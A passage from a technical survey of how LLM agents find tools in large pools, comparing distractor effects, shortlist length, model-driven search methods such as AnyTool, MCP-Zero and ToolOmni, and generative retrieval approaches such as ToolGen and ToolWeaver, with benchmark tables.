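| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 5% / 18% |
| Claude-4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 66% / 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 89% / 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% | 86% / 67% |

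Removing the gold tools hurt the two weaker models more than adding five distractors did. The three stronger models did well in every condition, mostly because they could solve the problems without tools. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on tasks that require a tool, such as posting a message to Slack.

On such tasks, missing APIs cause far more failures than extra ones. In Zhang's AppWorld check, the agent solved all 21 tasks whose shortlist included every API it needed, despite the extra ones, but only 2 of the 39 tasks whose shortlist was incomplete.

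### More tools in the prompt

An early test found no harm from extra tools. In *Toolshed*, Lumer, Subbiah and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o from 1 tool up to 128, the most that major providers then accepted in one request. The model's score for choosing the tool and filling in its inputs stayed between 97% and 100%. However, the tools came from Seal-Tools, a dataset designed to avoid overlap between tools, and each request needed only one round of calls. The researchers warned that results might differ for tools from a single field or tasks with dependent steps.

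In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) tested models on lists of 49 to 741 tools. For each of 858 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of whether a model writes the right call, they placed the correct function at different positions in a list of randomly chosen functions. The table gives each model's best and worst accuracy on the simplest group of requests, across all list lengths and positions.

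| Model | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 76% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 45% |
| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 94% | 0% |

The distractors were random and mostly unrelated to the request, so confusion between similar tools can explain only a small part of the decline. The models often wrote calls in an invalid format, and Mistral Large invented function names, so many errors did not come from choosing the wrong tool. With 741 tools, ToolACE-8B's accuracy ranged from 28% to 71% depending only on where the correct function appeared in the list, and it tended to be higher when the function came late.

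A newer model also lost accuracy when given more tools. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, describe a system at Alibaba Cloud that connects agents to thousands of tools. They gave Qwen3.6-plus every tool in pools of different sizes drawn from ToolBench. It picked the target tool 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% with 640. At 640 tools, every retrieval method they tested gave better results than the full list. The share of requests for which the model called no tool also rose from 8% to 19% as the number of tools grew.

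Part of the drop on ToolBench may come from the labels. Li and colleagues counted only the target as correct, and a pool of 640 tools probably contains more equivalents of the target than a pool of 15.

*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper decline in a smaller model. When Qwen3.5-9B received every tool, its accuracy fell to 34.5% as the pool grew from 30 to 240 tools. When it received a short list chosen for each type of task, its accuracy stayed at 53.8% or above.

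Models released in 2026 therefore still perform worse when the prompt contains hundreds of tools. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 with that many tools, so the size of the effect for those models is unknown.

### Many distractors or similar ones

A retriever selects the tools that most resemble the request, so the wrong tools it returns tend to resemble the request too. Choosing from a shortlist of 15 might therefore be harder than choosing from 15 random tools.

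Choi and colleagues independently varied the number of distractors, from 5 to 50, and their similarity to the gold tools. Similarity had five levels, from random tools in other branches of mathematics to those that shared the most keywords with the gold tools. For GPT-4o-mini, neither had a consistent effect, and the number of dependent steps in a problem made a much bigger difference. The model scored between 79% and 89% on three-step problems across all 20 combinations of number and similarity. On six-step problems, it scored between 47% and 72%, with no steady decline as distractors increased from 5 to 50.

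The effect of similarity varied among the other models. Qwen2.5-7B still solved 94% of the problems it had solved with the gold tools alone when the least similar distractors were added, and 87% when the most similar were added. For Llama3-8B, the share rose from 66% to 73%. A similar mathematical tool may sometimes provide another way to reach the answer, which is less likely when the choice is between creating an issue and deleting one.

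A stronger model showed clearer signs of confusion. Repantis and colleagues used BM25 to rank 370 BFCL functions and gave the top five to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to choose exactly one. When the correct function was on the list, Claude chose it 87.1% of the time. In the 23 cases where BM25 ranked the correct function between second and fifth because another function matched the request's wording better, Claude chose correctly only 60.9% of the time.

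Some of those errors may be harmless. The pool contains `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`, but each request has only one labelled answer.

Alibaba's test on its own catalogue of 3,616 cloud tools can distinguish tools the retriever missed from wrong choices by the model. Each retriever passed 15 candidates to Qwen3.6-plus. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

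| Retriever | Target in the top 15 | Model picks the target | Model picks the target when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and embeddings combined | 98.2% | 81.6% | 83% |
| Embeddings alone | 83.1% | 72.1% | 87% |
| ToolBench's fine-tuned retriever | 78.6% | 70.6% | 90% |

With the combined search, a missing target accounts for only 1.8 points of the 18.4% error rate. In the other failures, the model had the right tool in its prompt but did not choose it. Better recall could therefore do little for this system, but clearer tool definitions or a stronger model might help.

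The combined search finds the target for some requests where the other retrievers miss it, and those requests are probably also harder for the model. The last column therefore does not show that better retrieval confuses the model.

### Tokens and waiting time

Li and colleagues also measured how longer lists affect the time from the start of the tool search to the arrival of the tool call. They tested a model they call Qwen3-Plus on requests to manage cloud servers and networks.

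| Tools in the prompt | Average time | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.2 seconds | 21,200 |
| 30 | 8.3 seconds | 39,500 |
| 60 | 14.4 seconds | 79,800 |
| All 372 | 55.7 seconds | 505,900 |

Each definition takes about 1,400 tokens, roughly 20 times PayPal's average, so the savings would be smaller for most pools. Between the shortest and longest lists, each extra tool added about 0.14 seconds. The search took about a quarter of a second. Another model, Qwen3-MAX, took more than 100 seconds with 120 tools in the prompt and more than 200 seconds with 180.

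### When every needed tool is missing

In their comparison of retrieving first and planning first, Zhang, Surana and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash planned to use wrong APIs about 70% of the time when the shortlist contained no correct ones. The table shows how often it refused instead.

| Requests | Refusals, retrieve first | Refusals, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 28% | 26% |
| G2 | 47% | 27% |
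| G3 | 40% | 33% |

Assuming the model used wrong APIs whenever it did not refuse, the rate of wrong API use ranged from 53% to 74%, so 70% is only a rough summary.

The biggest difference is on G2 requests. The researchers suggest that searching with the user's request returned obviously unrelated APIs, while searching with imagined tools returned ones that looked right but did the wrong job. This would make a convincing wrong API more dangerous than an obviously unrelated one, because the agent has less reason to stop. The explanation is plausible, but nobody rated how convincing the wrong APIs looked, and the two methods failed on different sets of requests, which may have differed in other ways.

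The experiment probably overstates how often an agent would act on wrong tools. The researchers prompted the model to "select the best API(s)" without mentioning that it could decline. Some APIs counted as wrong may also have been equivalent to the labeled ones but missing from ToolBench's labels. Since the researchers did not run any calls, the results don't show how many plans would have failed or done damage.

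The "pass rate" in the same study hides this problem. It counts any plan that names at least one API, so a plan that uses the wrong tool scores higher than a justified refusal. On G2 requests, planning first had a pass rate of 85.5% but a recall of 18.8%.

Models respond differently to a list of unsuitable tools. In Choi and colleagues' mathematics test, Claude-4.6 called tools much less often when it had only distractors, while Llama3-8B still called them on 93% of problems and solved only 8%.

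At least 96% of the APIs in Gemini's plans came from the shortlist it had received. An agent that can't search again is therefore largely limited to the APIs the retriever returns.

### Why two tests on retrieved tools disagree

In Qin and colleagues' ToolBench tests, the agent did as well with retrieved APIs as with the labelled ones. But when Shi and colleagues replaced the labelled tools with retrieved ones, GPT-3.5's pass rate fell by 11.4 points, to 50.6%.

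The difference most likely comes from the quality of the retrievers. Qin and colleagues searched ToolBench's own APIs with a retriever trained on ToolBench requests, while general-purpose retrievers do much worse on ToolRet's merged pool. If Shi and colleagues' agent received candidates that poor, it would often have lacked a tool it needed.

When a good retriever misses a labelled API, it often returns an equivalent one. If a labelled API fails, an agent whose list includes alternatives can try one of them, so it can outperform an agent given only the labelled APIs.

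The agents also differed. Qin and colleagues trained theirs on ToolBench tasks and let it go back and try another path after a failed call, which would help it recover from a poor candidate. Running one agent with both kinds of retriever on the same pool would show how much each difference matters.

### How long the shortlist should be

When a request needs one tool, the agent's chance of choosing it is the chance that the shortlist contains it multiplied by the chance that the agent picks it from a list of that length. Lumer and colleagues use this formula to choose k, the length of the shortlist. A longer list is more likely to contain the tool, but the agent may be less likely to pick it when it is there.

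Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested both sides of this trade-off with 15 tools, seven useful for at least some tasks and eight distractors. Their method, LOTS, prunes the tool list for each recurring type of task. It removes one tool's output at a time from the records of earlier requests and measures how much this lowers the probability the model assigns to its original answer. LOTS then drops the tools whose removal makes little difference. The table shows accuracy for three of the eight models.

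| Model | No tools | All 15 tools | BM25 shortlist | List pruned by LOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 56.5% | 10.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8% | 69.6% | 19.3% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12.8% | 86.7% | 37.5% | 91.4% |

Across the eight models, shortening the tool list raised accuracy by 3.8 to 25 points when the tools to remove were chosen well. BM25 also shortened the list, but accuracy fell by 26 to 52 points, probably because it dropped tools that the task needed. A developer with only 15 tools would do better to send them all than to rely on BM25. LOTS cannot replace a retriever when requests are new, because the researchers fitted each list on 80 earlier requests of the same type and used the correct answers to those requests to decide how many tools to keep.

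The length of the list can also vary by request. Repantis and colleagues trained a small program to go through the ranked tools one at a time and decide after each whether to stop. They based its reward on their Bits-over-Random score, which is higher when the correct tool is found in a shorter list. They compared this program with always returning the top five tools, using the 600 ToolBench requests described earlier.

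| Rank of the correct tool | Requests | Found with five tools | Found with adaptive length | Average adaptive length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 272 | 100% | 100% | 2.5 |
| 2nd to 5th | 116 | 100% | 74.4% | 4.8 |
| 6th to 20th | 76 | 0% | 16.7% | 5.7 |
| Below 20th | 136 | 0% | 0.2% | 6.9 |
| All requests | 600 | 64.7% | 61.9% | 4.4 |

A fixed list of five tools cannot include any tool ranked 6th to 20th, so it found none in the third row. The researchers emphasise that the adaptive program found some. Compared with the fixed list, the program gained about 13 requests in that row and lost about 30 in the row above, while saving an average of only 0.6 tool definitions per request.

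A fixed list of 20 would have contained the correct tool for 77.3% of requests. The extra 15 tools would cancel out that gain only if the agent's accuracy in choosing from the list fell by about a sixth, for example from 90% to 75%.

The adaptive program did better on BFCL with BM25. It included the correct function for 90.3% of requests with an average of 7.4 tools, while a fixed list needed 50 tools to reach 90.8%. Improving the ranking helped more, since a fixed list of five tools reached 97.5% when an embedding model replaced BM25.

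Shorter lists seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose. The researchers retrained the program for this test, and its BM25 lists averaged 2.2 functions.

| Shortlist | Correct function present | Claude chooses it when present | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive length | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Five functions | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The figures in the middle column cover different sets of requests. The adaptive lists more often lacked the correct function when BM25 had ranked it below first, which removed many of the hardest choices from the calculation. On the 23 requests where BM25 ranked the correct function second to fifth, Claude was right 60.9% of the time with five functions and about 48% of the time with the adaptive lists, including lists that omitted the correct function.

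## Language models that search the tool pool themselves

Most of the retrievers described so far search once, before the agent starts work. A language model can take over part of the search by reordering a retriever's results, browsing the pool by category, or writing its own queries and reading the results before searching again. This can help it recover from a bad first search, but each extra step needs another model call.

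### Reranking a finished list

The simplest approach keeps the retriever and has a language model reorder its results. In ToolRet's test, reordering with GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered NV-Embed-v1's NDCG@10 from 33.8 to 30.8. Shi and colleagues got an even lower score, 28.8, with the open-weight model Mixtral-8x22B. Almost all of GPT-3.5's loss was on customized apps, whose definitions are free-form prose. The score there fell from 40.5 to 32.3, but it fell by less than a point on web APIs and code functions.

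These models are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4.1's reordering added about four points in the ToolDreamer experiment, but it also had better candidates, because the program had already searched separately for each imagined tool. GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, and most tests of newer models have the model run the search.

### AnyTool: browsing by category

Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, did without an embedding search. Their system uses GPT-4 agents to browse ToolBench's 16,000 APIs through RapidAPI's own categories and products:

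1. A "meta-agent" reads the list of categories, looks up the products in those that seem relevant, and starts a category agent for each one it selects.
2. Each category agent reads product descriptions and passes groups of up to five similar products to tool agents.
3. Each tool agent reads the APIs of its products and adds promising ones to a shared list. It can also check whether the list is now sufficient for the request.
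4. The search stops when that check succeeds, when the list reaches 64 APIs, or when the agents have finished exploring. A cap of 200,000 tokens covers the whole process.
5. A separate agent, the solver, attempts the task with the listed APIs.
6. If the solver gives up, or GPT-4 judges its answer inadequate, the program tells the search agents why and restarts those that had not finished. It starts with the tool agents and works up to the meta-agent. The solver then tries again without the APIs it had rejected.

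AnyTool solved an average of 58.2% of ToolBench requests, after the researchers removed those that no API could answer. GPT-4 solved 31.8% with ToolBench's fine-tuned retriever and 38.9% with the labelled APIs. The table shows how AnyTool performed on two groups of requests when the researchers removed parts of the system. GPT-4 was the solver in every row.

| System | G2 (107 requests) | G3 (38 requests) |
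|---|---|---|
| ToolBench's retriever | 23.4% | 2.6% |
| Labelled APIs | 38.3% | 18.4% |
| AnyTool without retries | 19.6% | 15.8% |
| AnyTool without the hierarchy | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Full AnyTool | 58.9% | 63.2% |

Without retries, AnyTool did slightly worse on G2 than the fine-tuned retriever, so its large lead depends on repeated attempts. GPT-4 both triggered retries and graded the answers, so AnyTool could keep trying until an answer passed, while the other systems got no such feedback. This advantage matters less if the grading is accurate, and GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones 96.5% of the time on one group of requests.

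Du and colleagues also found a flaw in ToolBench's original scoring, which counted a request as passed if the retrieved APIs could not solve it. Randomly chosen APIs scored 99.0% under this rule. The flaw casts doubt on the earlier finding that ToolBench agents did as well with retrieved APIs as with labelled ones. When Du and colleagues counted only solved requests, ToolBench's own agent solved 22.9% with retrieved APIs and 25.6% with labelled ones. The gap for GPT-4 was wider, at 7.1 points.

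### MCP-Zero: asking for a missing tool

In *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025), the model writes a short request whenever it lacks a tool. The request names the server or kind of platform needed, and an operation. For the login-bug task, the model might write "GitHub" and "search issues by keyword".

The program first compares the server field with each server's description and with a longer summary that a language model has written, and keeps the higher similarity. It then ranks the tools on the best-matching servers:

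```
score = (server similarity × tool similarity) × the larger of the two
```

The last factor favours a strong match on one field. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of 0.38, while two similarities of 0.7 give 0.34.

The model can write further requests as the task proceeds. For example, after reading that `slack_post_message` requires a channel ID, it can ask for a tool that lists channels. A search based on the user's words would probably miss that tool.

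The original experiments barely test this advantage. One used API-Bank conversations and a pool of only 48 tools, with no servers to choose between. The right tool came first 71.6% of the time when the program searched with the user's words, and 95% to 97% of the time when it searched with requests written by Claude 3.5, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5. Giving the model all 48 definitions worked about as well for GPT-4.1 and Gemini (both above 94%) but much worse for Claude 3.5 (69%). The main benefit for GPT-4.1 and Gemini was therefore a shorter prompt, which averaged 111 tokens instead of 6,308.

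Dong and colleagues could not find details of MCP-Zero's repeated searching in its paper or code. When they tested it on their own benchmark, they instead had a language model split the request in advance. Like Zhang's comparison, that test does not show how well MCP-Zero works when the model can react to the search results.

### ToolOmni: learning to search by trial and error

AnyTool and MCP-Zero rely on prompts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolOmni*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to search. It first learned to imitate about 28,000 example searches and 33,000 examples of tool use from ToolBench. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model made five attempts at each request and a program scored them:

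```
search reward = a × correct format
              + b × share of gold tools found × share of those kept in the final list
```

If the model found two of the three tools for the login-bug request but kept only one, the second term would be b × 0.67 × 0.5, or 0.33b. Of the five attempts, training makes those that score above the average more likely and the others less likely. The model can earn a second reward for completing the task, but only after a search that found every gold tool, so that it does not learn to answer without the tools it needs.

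Reinforcement learning improved the model's search ability far more than the imitation stage did. Average NDCG was 78.3 for the full model, 77.8 without the imitation stage, and 49.3 without reinforcement learning.

The trained ToolOmni model put a correct tool first more often than ToolBench's 2023 retriever, with an NDCG@1 of 81.9 against 78.2, but its NDCG@5 was slightly lower, at 76.8 against 78.0. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower NDCG@5 to ToolOmni returning fewer than five tools when it assesses its list as complete.

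The next table shows the share of tasks each agent solved. ToolOmni searched the tool pool itself, and the other two used the 2023 retriever.

| Agent | With labelled tools | With tools from a search |
|---|---|---|
| ToolOmni | 54.7% | 54.1% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 42.9% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.0% | 42.4% |

ToolOmni led ToolLLaMA by about 11 points after a search and by 12 points when both were given the labelled tools, so its advantage over that agent comes from using tools better. Only the comparison with GPT-3.5 suggests a benefit from searching.

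ToolOmni also solved 56% of tasks from API categories left out of its training data, so it did more than memorise familiar APIs. However, it has to finish searching before it calls its first tool, and cannot search again if a result shows that it needs another. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Searching in the middle of a task

LiveMCPBench and PlanBench-XL test agents that can search at any point. LiveMCPBench has 95 everyday tasks, such as analysing spreadsheets and finding travel tickets. Each search returns five of its 527 tools, ranked by MCP-Zero's formula. The table shows averages per task for six of the twelve models.

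| Model | Tasks solved | Searches | Tool calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 3.0 | 5.6 | 6.1 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 4.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 million |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 2.9 | 7.2 | 6.8 million |
| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 million |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 million |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 million |

The best models searched more, but GPT-5 searched about as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and solved far fewer tasks. Mo attributes nearly half of all failures to retrieval errors. A language model graded the results and agreed with human graders only about 80% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. All twelve models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

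*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has longer chains of dependent steps. It contains 327 retail tasks for a pool of 1,665 tools, and each task needs at least five different tool calls. In one task, the agent must find out when a refund was completed, given only a customer name and a shipment ID. It has to get from the shipment to the order, then to the return request, the internal review and the refund transaction before it can look up the time. The agent can search for tools by the information it has, the information it wants, or both.

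GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of the tasks correctly. The researchers then replaced some of the needed tools with faulty ones, always leaving at least one route to the answer. Accuracy fell to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Agents had particular trouble with tools that failed without an error message, such as one that gave a refund's status as "tuna".

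### Invented tool names

*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that weaker models sometimes skip the search and call a tool that doesn't exist. It tested seven MCP gateways, which are services that connect agents to many MCP servers at once. Four give the agent every tool definition, and the other three give it only a few functions for finding tools. With Enkrypt, the agent looks through the servers first and then their tools. With Strata, it searches by description. Bifrost presents each server as a file, which the agent reads before writing code to call the tools.

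The table shows the share of 150 tasks completed. In the last column, the researchers added 1,500 tools unrelated to the tasks.

| Gateway | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, 1,500 extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list (average of four) | 75.3% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| Enkrypt | 23.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| Strata | 59.3% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| Bifrost | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.7% |

GPT-5.1's 37.6-point loss mentioned earlier, compared with 11.9 points for full lists, is an average over the three search gateways. GPT-5.1 lost 63.4 points with Enkrypt's layered search, 26.7 with Bifrost and 22.7 with Strata. With Enkrypt and Strata, it often skipped the search and invented tool names and parameters. With Bifrost, it often wrote invalid code, which is a different problem from poor searching.

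Running GPT-5.1 in another agent program, OpenClaw, raised its average on the search gateways from 47.5% to 71.8%, so a stronger model is not the only way to improve results. Enkrypt's design also contributed to its failures, because it returned long configuration data with each tool, and its default method for listing tools often timed out when there were many.

With GPT-5.4, searching worked about as well as sending the full list of tools, and slightly better once the pool was large. The difference at 1,500 extra tools was 2.3 points, or three to four tasks, measured in a single run. The extra tools were also easy to ignore, because the researchers had removed any that overlapped with the tasks.

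Models rarely search unless they have to. Amazon's AgentCore, one of the full-list gateways, also offers a search function, but the agents used it in only 31 of 5,400 runs.

A model that calls an invented tool gets an error. If it searches for one instead, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the Reddit client it invented, the mistake is harder to notice because an embedding search always returns the nearest matches.

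### Stopping early and never asking

In Zhang's comparison, AnyTool often stopped searching before it had found the APIs that supply the inputs other APIs need. Its own check makes this more likely, because the model can judge a list of APIs sufficient even when it lacks a required login step.

A model can also fail to search for a tool it needs. Partee and colleagues examined 24 required tools that the first search had missed in tests of Arcade's system, and attributed only one miss to the ranking. Ten of the tools turned up later, when the agent searched for a step it had not mentioned at first, and 13 never appeared in any search. A better retriever would help little when an agent leaves out a step while splitting up the task.

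Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026), in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, show that newer models still have much room for improvement. They tested three models from 2026 on 75 PlanBench-XL tasks, using a pool that combined PlanBench-XL's tools with 232 others. A task counted as solved only if the answer was right and the agent had correctly called all the required tools.

| Tools the agent received | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
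|---|---|---|---|
| Only the required tools | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Top 50 from one search | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 500 from one search | 19% | 31% | 23% |
| Repeated searches with MCP-Zero | 19% | 37% | 32% |
| Repeated searches with BRIA | 23% | 37% | 39% |

Two of the models solved every task when they were given the right tools, but none solved 40% when they had to find the tools themselves. Searching repeatedly clearly beat a single search that retrieved 50 tools, and usually beat one that retrieved 500, but most of the difficulty of finding tools remained. Using MCP-Zero, GPT-6 Luna found 44% of the required tools across all tasks, and found a full set of tools for reaching the answer in only 68 of the 327 tasks.

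Before each search, BRIA, the researchers' own method, has the model describe what it has, what it needs and why. This raised the share of required tools found to 57% and the number of complete routes to 83. When several tools might work, BRIA also tries each in a separate copy of the conversation and keeps only the useful results.

That second feature helps when a plausible tool doesn't return the answer. One task in another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, was to find the title and price of a video game bought on a particular date. An agent using MCP-Zero found a purchase record without a title and concluded that it could not identify the game. BRIA searched two databases separately and found the answer in one of them.

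Models can also search for too long. FitText, which keeps refining its description of the tool it needs, used up its search budget in 52 to 68 of the 75 PlanBench-XL runs, depending on the model.

Stronger models have therefore reduced invented names much more than incomplete searches. GPT-5.4 handled every GatewayBench gateway well but solved only about half of PlanBench-XL, where the agent has to work out most of the intermediate steps itself. Neither GatewayBench nor Mazhar and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may plan these searches better.

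### What the searches cost

AnyTool averaged 43 model calls and 135,000 tokens per request in its original tests, including retries. In Zhang's comparison, its search alone took about five minutes. ToolOmni needs much less computation. It averages three searches and uses a model small enough to run on one graphics card.

The number of input tokens used in repeated searching depends heavily on the method. On PlanBench-XL, BRIA used about 0.7 to 1 million input tokens per task, and MCP-Zero used more than twice as many. BRIA drops failed attempts from the conversation, but this explains little of the difference. When Mazhar and colleagues had it keep the results of every attempt, its input rose by only 3% to 6%.

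Whether searching costs less than sending every definition depends on the size of the pool. Zheng and colleagues measured both with GPT-5.4:

| Extra tools | Tokens per turn, full list | Tokens per turn, search | Time per task, full list | Time per task, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,300 | 9,100 | 21 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 1,500 | 233,300 | 12,600 | 64 seconds | 39 seconds |

Listing every tool in the prompt was faster than searching when there were 500 extra tools, but slower when there were 1,000. Prompt caching would make the longer prompts cheaper, so searching may only start to save money with a larger tool pool than token counts alone indicate.

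## Language models that recall tools from their weights

A language model can also choose tools without a search index and without tool definitions in its prompt. In this approach, called generative retrieval, each tool has a code, and the model learns to write the code of the right tool for each request. The model's weights store the links between requests and tools, so changing the tool pool may require more training.

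### ToolGen: one token per tool

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ToolGen*, trained Llama-3-8B to recall 46,985 ToolBench APIs. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and picking a likely one. The researchers added one new token per API to the model's 128,256 existing ones, so it can name a tool in a single step. Training had three stages:

1. The model reads each API's definition and learns to output its token.
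2. The model reads requests and learns to output the tokens of their gold APIs, using 489,702 examples.
3. The model imitates 183,336 records of agents carrying out tasks. At each step it writes a thought and then a tool token. The program looks up that tool's definition and adds it to the prompt, and the model fills in the inputs.

The first two stages use the same loss as contrastive training, −ln(*p*), but compare the correct token with every other token in the vocabulary instead of a few negatives. Equivalent tools that aren't labelled as correct therefore always count as wrong.

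When the model should output a tool token, the program sets the probability of all non-tool tokens to zero. Without this restriction, 7% of ToolGen's choices were not tools. The restriction hardly changed retrieval scores, because the valid tokens already ranked highest.

Codes made of several tokens need a prefix tree, which lists the tokens that can follow each partial code. A beam search then extends several partial codes and keeps the most probable. Wang and colleagues found that beam search favours long codes when tool names are used as codes. For example, two names might both start with "get music from", after which the model gives "usa" a probability of 70% and "spain" 30%. If the first name ends there and the second has a long, unique ending, the tree allows only one option for each remaining token, so each has a probability of 1. Because the search averages a name's score over its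 length, the less likely tool wins once its name reaches 14 tokens. Giving each tool a single token avoids this bias.

### Results on 47,000 APIs

The table gives NDCG@5 when each retriever searched all the APIs.

| Retriever | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 25.6 | 22.2 | 12.3 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 55.9 | 39.6 | 20.7 |
| ToolBench retriever of 2023 | 75.0 | 63.6 | 42.9 |
| ToolGen | 91.5 | 88.8 | 84.8 |
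| ToolGen without the first stage | 89.4 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| ToolGen without the second stage | 13.9 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

ToolGen clearly beat the fine-tuned ToolBench retriever, but that retriever has about 110 million parameters, compared with ToolGen's 8 billion. The fine-tuned embedding model in *MagicSelector*, which has 4 billion parameters, came close to ToolGen's average of 88.4, although the test conditions may have differed. Much of ToolGen's lead over the ToolBench retriever could therefore come from its size.

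The lead also had little effect on how many tasks were finished. ToolGen solved 53.3%, compared with 51.6% for an agent based on the same Llama model and using the 2023 retriever.

### Related codes for related tools

If each tool has a single token, the tokens don't show which tools are related. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each tool a code of two tokens, and related tools can share the first. For example, a weather tool and an air-quality tool might have the codes (12, 5) and (12, 80), since both help a user decide whether to take a child to the park.

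An embedding model turns each tool definition into a vector, which a small network shortens to 64 numbers. The program then finds the closest match in a list of 1,024 learned vectors, subtracts it, and finds the closest match to the remainder in a second list. The positions of the two matches form the tool's code. This adds only 2,048 tokens to the vocabulary but allows about a million codes.

While the program learns the two lists, it also pulls together tools that agents have used for the same tasks. The strength of the pull depends on how often they occur together:

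```
weight = times used together / √(uses of tool A × uses of tool B)
```

If agents used one tool 50 times, another 72 times, and both together 30 times, the weight is 30/60, or 0.5. Another rule spreads tools evenly over the second list, so two tools rarely get the same code.

In Fang and colleagues' tests, ToolWeaver's NDCG@5 was about two points higher than ToolGen's on G1, three on G2 and four on G3. ToolWeaver's agent solved 52.2% of G3 tasks, compared with 36.3% for ToolGen's, but the two were about equal on G1 and G2. ToolGen had solved 47.5% of G3 tasks in its original test, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap. Shared codes do not always help, as ToolWeaver's agent solved only 17.5% of G3 tasks when the codes came from ordinary clustering.

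### Matching unseen tools through internal states

*Chain-of-Tools* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and uses its hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing a text. LLaMA2-7B processes the request and each tool's description separately. Small trained networks adjust the hidden state at the end of each text, and the program picks the tool whose vector best matches the request's. Before each new token of the answer, another small network decides whether to call a tool.

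This is in effect an embedding retriever built from the agent's own model, so a developer can add a tool without retraining.

The researchers tested the method on 1,836 tools, 837 of which were absent from the training data. It chose the correct tool for 35.1% of questions about familiar tools and 10.4% of questions about unseen ones. For unseen tools, the correct tool was in its top five choices 33.7% of the time. ToolkenGPT, which trains one token per tool and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, scored 23.8% on familiar tools and 0% on unseen ones.

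The result shows that hidden states can help match requests to new tools, since a random choice would be right only about 0.05% of the time. But 10.4% is too low for practical use, and the test did not compare the method with an ordinary embedding model. In addition, the "tools" were relations in a knowledge base, each of which looks up one kind of fact, rather than working APIs.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) cites evidence that a model's hidden states also reveal, before it writes anything, whether it needs a tool. This is a simpler question than which tool it needs.

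### ToolSense: shorter requests

ToolBench requests are long and often repeat the wording of the documentation. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) tests how much ToolGen's method depends on this by using more realistic requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 500 short ones, such as "Show me pre-game odds for today's matches". About a third have one correct tool, a third have two or three, and the rest state a broad goal that involves at least four.

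The researchers trained several models on the usual ToolBench requests. With one token per tool, Gemma 3 4B included a correct tool in its first 50 results for 95.7% of G1 requests but only 43.8% of short requests. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did so for 47.0% of G1 requests and 55.6% of short requests.

The comparison with the embedding model is less reliable than the drop itself. The labelled tools for each request came from a group that the same embedding model had rated as similar, which may favour that model. The scoring may also differ. Some token models have scores such as 27.1%, which is not a possible share of 500 requests, so these models probably got partial credit for finding some of a request's tools. The embedding model's score fits the all-or-nothing rule that the paper describes.

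On requests with a single correct tool, which avoid the scoring problem, Gemma models with one token per tool scored 58% to 64%, far below their G1 results. Qwen3.5-4B, a different model of the same size, scored about 56% on the full set of short requests, roughly the same as the embedding model.

Training on short requests largely closed the gap. When Hathidara and colleagues replaced the second stage's data with 284,567 pairs of short requests and tools, Gemma's score on the short test rose from 43.8% to 87.8%. But its G1 score fell from 95.7% to 86.6%, and its G3 score fell from 84.6% to 61.8%. A developer would therefore need training requests in every style users are likely to write.

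### ToolSense: factual questions

ToolSense also tests whether the models have learned what their tools do. The model receives a tool's token, without its definition, and a question such as "Does this tool process image inputs?" There are 500 yes-or-no questions and 496 with four options. The program selects the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model isn't penalized for bad formatting.

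The table shows accuracy before and after the models learned to retrieve. Most of them followed ToolGen's method, with two exceptions. One used separate tokens for product and endpoint. The other had more varied exercises in the first stage and used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves most of the original ones unchanged.

| Model | Four options, before | Four options, after | Yes or no, after |
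|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.4% | 31.4% | 50.0% |
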